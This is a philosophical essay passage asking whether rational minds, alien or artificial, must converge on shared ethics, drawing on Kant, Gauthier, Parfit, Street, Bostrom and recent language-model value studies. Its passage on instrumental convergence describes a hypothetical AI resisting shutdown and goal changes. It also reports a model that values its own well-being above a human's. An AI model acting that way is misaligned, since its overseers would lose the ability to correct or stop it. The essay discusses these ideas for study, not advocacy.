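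Bohlander objects to the assumption that advanced beings will be ethical because they are rational. Germany had one of the most advanced scientific communities of its time, and the Nazis used its science rationally to pursue an immoral policy. He adds that the first aliens we meet might be criminals, or machines with little experience of living beings. Durham University's *Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence and Human Law* (2023), which introduces his later book, describes relying on alien altruism as "wishful thinking". The Nazi regime, which lasted twelve years, shows that science and cruelty can coexist for a while, but Lemarchand's claim is about the long term. Nobody knows of a technological civilization that has lasted even 10,000 years, so neither side has the evidence it needs.

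### Deciding how humans should behave

Bohlander thinks people should stop guessing about alien morals and decide what their own position would be. He suggests starting from human rights law, which writers on metalaw have mostly ignored. In 2020 the lawyer Richard Bilder pointed out in the *American Journal of International Law* that no binding legal rules cover the search for extraterrestrials, and suggested that governments begin with non-binding declarations.

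The theologian Ted Peters proposes different frameworks of responsibility toward aliens, depending on whether they are less intelligent than humans, equally intelligent or more intelligent. This fits the fact that contact between equals is unlikely, but it ranks civilizations by intelligence. Counterbalance's *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, from the same essay, notes that we could rank them by altruistic love instead, which might put a less intelligent species above a more intelligent one.

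The same decisions affect what we put in messages. Freudenthal's Lincos includes a scene about promises, which presents humans as beings who keep their word. A sender could also describe wars and broken treaties to let recipients judge the risk of replying. If the theory of repeated games is right, recipients have good reason to want this information, because a partner's past behavior is the best guide to whether cooperation will last. No human institution has the authority to decide how honest such a message should be.

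In Bohlander's hardest case, a ship carrying most of the members of a nomadic species arrives in Earth's orbit, and humans have good reason to believe that the nomads will enslave or exterminate them unless they destroy the ship. Human law forbids genocide, but its drafters had only human victims in mind, and Bohlander asks whether it would still forbid destroying the ship. Fasan's rules give the nomads a right to living space and humans a right to defend themselves, and there would be no judge to decide between them.

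## Could reasoning alone lead very different minds to the same ethics?

The humans and the nomads in Bohlander's example have no judge, but they could still argue. Two species that disagreed about a sum could settle it by reasoning, and some philosophers think careful reasoning would also lead them to agree on how to treat each other.

To test this, we can imagine a mind that reasons perfectly but shares none of our values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose this AI has proved every theorem about cooperation, including the one that honesty benefits two traders who will probably meet again. It knows that the tourists on the beach would suffer if it drove them off, and that their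 feet keep moving the sand it is counting. If it drives them off, has it made a mistake in its reasoning?

### Laws and bargains

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that the same moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and that reason alone can discover it. Some commands apply only to those with a certain aim. For example, the advice to stay near the beach applies only to someone who wants to count the sand. Kant thought that a moral command has to apply whatever we want, so it can't rest on any particular aim. He concluded that the one requirement left is to act only on rules that we could want everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. His plan works only because other people don't all do the same. If everyone in need did, nobody would believe such promises, and he wouldn't get the loan.

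The sand-counter can accept all this and still lie to a lender. It needs the lender to believe only this one promise, and it isn't proposing that anyone else lie. To rule out the lie, Kant also needs the claim that a rational being must act only on rules fit for everyone, which his critics deny. The sand-counter could even propose a rule for everyone, "let everyone help to count the sand", and would be glad if we all followed it.

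The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has tried to supply the missing step. Baker (2016), in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics*, says she aims to show that people who value anything at all thereby take on moral obligations. Roughly, if I think something is worth doing because I have chosen it, I must think that my choices can make things worthwhile, and I have no good reason to deny that yours can too. Baker agrees that the argument doesn't work for someone who values nothing, and thinks it also fails for some people who do value things. It seems to fail for the sand-counter, which doesn't think its choice is what makes counting matter and would hand the job to a faster machine without regret.

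In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier assumed only that people pursue their own goals, and argued that they would still accept moral limits. Suppose two traders play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each trader therefore scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. But Gauthier thought that people can partly read one another's characters. If so, the kind of person who is honest with others of the same kind and cheats everyone else may score more than someone who always cheats.

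Suppose that half the traders are conditional traders of this kind and half always cheat. When two conditional traders meet, they recognize each other 90% of the time, and otherwise both cheat. When a conditional trader meets a cheat, the cheat fools her 20% of the time.

- Conditional traders average 2.8 points with their own kind and 0.8 with cheats, or 1.8 overall.
- Cheats average 1.8 points with conditional traders and 1 with other cheats, or 1.4 overall.

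If cheats fool people half the time, they average 2 while everyone else averages 1.65, so it pays to be a cheat. Gauthier's conclusion therefore depends on how well people can detect a bad character.

Gauthier's argument works better on the sand-counter than Kant's does. Bostrom describes how an artificial agent might lose good deals because nobody trusts it. It could then rewrite itself so that honoring its commitments becomes one of its final goals, and let its partners inspect the change. From then on it would value keeping promises, as we do, and would keep one even when breaking it would speed up the count. But it would have no reason to make commitments to anyone with nothing to trade. Gauthier accepted that his morality leaves out animals and people who cannot contribute.

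### The point of view of the universe

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who objected to Darwin's argument about bees, found two principles that seemed self-evident. One tells us to pursue our own good over our whole lives, and the other to promote everyone's good impartially. *The point of view of the universe*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that the two sometimes conflict and that Sidgwick never found a satisfactory way to choose between them.

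Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think that evolution gives us a reason to trust equal concern for everyone over concern for ourselves and our families. Natural selection favors animals that look after themselves and their families, so it would have given us those values whether or not they were correct. It would not have favored equal concern for complete strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people reached this principle by reason, as they reached higher mathematics, which our ancestors also did not need. Other reasoning species could then reach it too.

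Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and impartiality* that the argument defeats itself. Evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits our preference for our own children, it discredits that belief too, which leaves little for us to be impartially concerned about. If we can defend the belief despite its origin, we may be able to defend the preference in the same way. A 2025 article, also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones, but it recommends a more skeptical approach, partly because philosophers disagree.

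Sidgwick himself saw a limit to the argument for impartiality. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has to explain why other people's is not, but Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of egoism if he merely pursues his own happiness without making that claim. The sand-counter is in the same position, since it doesn't claim that counting sand is good from the point of view of the universe.

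Derek Parfit predicted agreement most directly. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and had no distorting influences. The sand-counter knows the facts and fears nothing, but it may lack the concept of a reason that applies to it regardless of its goal. If we call its passion for counting a distorting influence, and say the same about every mind that disagrees with us, Parfit's claim becomes true by definition.

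Human experts come closer to meeting his conditions, but they have not converged. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, roughly a third favored ethics based on duty, a third on consequences and a third on character. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set similar conditions in 2004, when he proposed that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes his proposal and questions whether all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding or too little time to think.

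In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared ethics with arithmetic. He suggested that we may be born with a rudimentary moral sense, as we are with a rudimentary number sense, and that reasoning then forces us to certain moral conclusions, as it forces us to accept that 2 + 2 = 4. He granted that many philosophers would find this too strong, and offered a weaker version in which two facts push any rational, social being that wants to survive toward morality. First, two parties can often both gain by being unselfish. Second, if I ask you to get off my foot, you won't take me seriously if I claim the right to stand on yours just because I am me. Pinker made an exception for a "Galactic Overlord", who has no need to persuade anyone. A powerful AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay would be in much the same position.

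### Consistent strangers

In 1977 the philosopher John Mackie argued that there are no objective values because moral codes vary. Scientists also disagree, but usually because their evidence is incomplete, whereas Mackie thought that moral disagreements mostly reflect different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. One reply is that all societies share a few basic principles and apply them to different circumstances. Mackie answered that people seldom derive their judgments from such principles, and instead find some acts admirable and others disgusting.

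People also don't think every moral question has a single right answer, as a sum does. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, reports a study that asked participants whether disagreements about various issues had a single right answer. They said yes in 60% to 85% of cases about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, but in only 15% about early abortion, although most classed abortion as a moral issue.

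Sharon Street's argument from evolution, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer were answering, is a greater threat to convergence. In 2006 she asked how moral truths are related to natural selection if they do not depend on us. If there is no relation, our values are like a boat bound for Bermuda but steered by the wind and tides, and only luck could have brought us to the truth. The alternative is that selection favored ancestors who saw moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because parents who value their children leave more descendants, which explains why they value them without mentioning truth. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel they should kill young that were not theirs, and females might not hold it against them.

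Street concludes that what a being has reason to do depends on what it already values. Her examples include a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, and a man devoted to counting blades of grass. Neither makes any mistake by his own standards. She also compares our chance of having found independent moral truths to that of holding a winning lottery ticket. *moral lottery* (2011) objects that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and that we have no similar reason to think torture is as likely to be good as bad. That is a reasonable defense of our own beliefs, but it gives us no reason to expect an alien species with other starting points to share them.

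Hopster distinguishes two kinds of moral objectivity. A claim may be true independently of anyone's attitudes, or it may hold from every standpoint. Convergence needs something like the second, because there could be moral truths of the first kind that the sand-counter never discovers, or discovers and ignores.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate action, but doesn't depend on that view, because a strong enough desire, such as a desire to count things, could outweigh any motivation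 that came from a moral belief.

Parfit thought that some desires are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. In a defense of this man discussed in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street suggests that if his preferences switch at midnight, the earlier and later stages of his life are in conflict. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational, because his orthogonality thesis requires only that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

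Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, Bostrom could still be right, because a mind might plan brilliantly but lack the ability to understand those facts. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share them, whatever the AI's designers intended. But this argument assumes that the AI is a genuine moral agent, and it is not clear that the sand-counter is one.

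Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't imply that a mind devoted to counting grains of sand is likely. He expects evolved aliens to resemble us more than artificial minds need to. Such aliens would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and a social species might resent free riders.

### What pushes minds toward arithmetic

Pinker's comparison of ethics with arithmetic depends on what forces minds toward the same arithmetic, since a number sense alone does not lead to arithmetic. Natural selection, simplicity, practical usefulness and checking by calculation all help explain why minds might converge, and each has some counterpart in ethics.

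Natural selection contributes at least as much to ethics as to arithmetic, since it gives animals a tendency to care for relatives and return favors as well as a rough sense of quantity. But mistaking three lions for one is dangerous however a species reproduces, while the treatment of brothers that selection favors depends on how the species reproduces, and so differs between humans and bees. The philosopher Richard Joyce has pointed to another difference. To explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one lion and another make two, we have to assume that there were two lions, but we can explain why it helped them to love their children without assuming that they ought to. Justin Clarke-Doane objects that the first explanation relies on facts about lions, not facts about numbers, but the facts about lions are enough to push different species toward the same answer. These evolutionary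 pressures don't apply to a sand-counter, because engineers built it.

Simplicity is a weaker influence on ethics. Simple moral rules often have close rivals, though Minsky expected simple ideas to have none. For example, "make total happiness as large as possible" and "make average happiness as large as possible" lead to the same choices as long as the population stays the same. But suppose ten people have 8 units of happiness each and we could add five people with 5 units each. The total would rise from 80 to 105 and the average would fall from 8 to 7, so we should add them under the first rule but not under the second. Neither rule is noticeably simpler than the other. Simplicity may even favor the sand-counter, since Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with human values.

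Some ethical behavior, like mathematics, is useful for many different goals. Anyone who builds a radio receiver needs measurement, whatever the receiver is for, and anyone who depends on partners who can retaliate has reason to keep agreements. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. But his examples include staying in existence and protecting one's final goals from change. These goals would lead the sand-counter to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or teach it compassion, and it would keep its agreements only as long as it needed its partners.

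The analogy between mathematics and ethics is weakest when it comes to checking by calculation. If the sand-counter adds wrongly, its total is wrong, so it has a reason of its own to find the mistake, but ignoring the tourists' pain doesn't affect the total. People can correct some moral errors by reasoning, such as defending a cruel practice with false claims about its victims, or condemning in others what they excuse in themselves. But Caligula and the sand-counter make no errors of this kind. Mathematicians can also keep rival systems, because clock arithmetic and ordinary arithmetic describe different things, whereas rival moral views can conflict over the same decision, such as whether the tourists stay on the beach.

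### What language models agree about

Language models might seem to offer evidence of moral convergence, because models from different companies often express similar values. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had models choose among options that stood for six kinds of moral concern. All of them chose care and fairness most often, and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and calculated how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models had more similar values.

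In *Utility Engineering*, larger language models had more similar values, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from overlapping text. Better reasoning could also explain the similarity, but some of the values don't look like something the models discovered by reasoning. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

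The similarity also depends on what researchers measure. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that more capable models differed more. *From Stability to Inconsistency* reports that models changed their answers when the same dilemma was reworded. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models tend toward Western liberal values but can express others when prompted with a different profile.

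*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the moral verdicts of humans and AI models, and the reasons behind them. Five human annotators, three per problem, and seven models judged 500 short moral problems. The three most advanced models agreed with one another on 91.2% of verdicts, slightly more than the humans did (88.1%). For everyday wrongs, the annotators and models also picked the principles that explained the verdict from a list of ten that included harm, honesty and justice. The overlap in the principles they picked, measured as in the comparison of Euclid's proofs, was 0.69 among the three models, 0.42 among the humans, and 0.35 between humans and models. The last two figures are fairly close, so the models' reasons were not very strange by human standards. But the models' reasons were much more similar to each other than the humans'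 were, which suggests a common source.

That source could be the training text or the tuning, in which developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. Developers tune for similar qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so their models may end up with similar values. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that models already settle on similar outputs before tuning. It examined outputs in general, not values, and ran its tuning experiments on only one small model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training text is mostly English, which can skew models toward Western values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes uniform values in models as a risk to society.

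*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. That may be a good reason not to expect a language model to care only about counting grains of sand. But it doesn't refute Bostrom, who expected that an artificial mind copied from a human one might inherit human motives.

One way to test whether a language model's moral judgments come from reasoning or from training is to ask it the same questions in different languages. If models had reasoned their way to moral truths, their judgments should be the same in Russian as in English, just as their answers to arithmetic problems should be. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same models' judgments varied with the language, with little sign of a common set of values behind them.

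Training can also change a model's values directly. *Utility Engineering* reports that when a small Llama model was trained to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers could also train a model to give wrong sums, but anyone could detect the resulting mistakes in bookkeeping and programming. A model trained to rank human lives differently could still do bookkeeping without errors.
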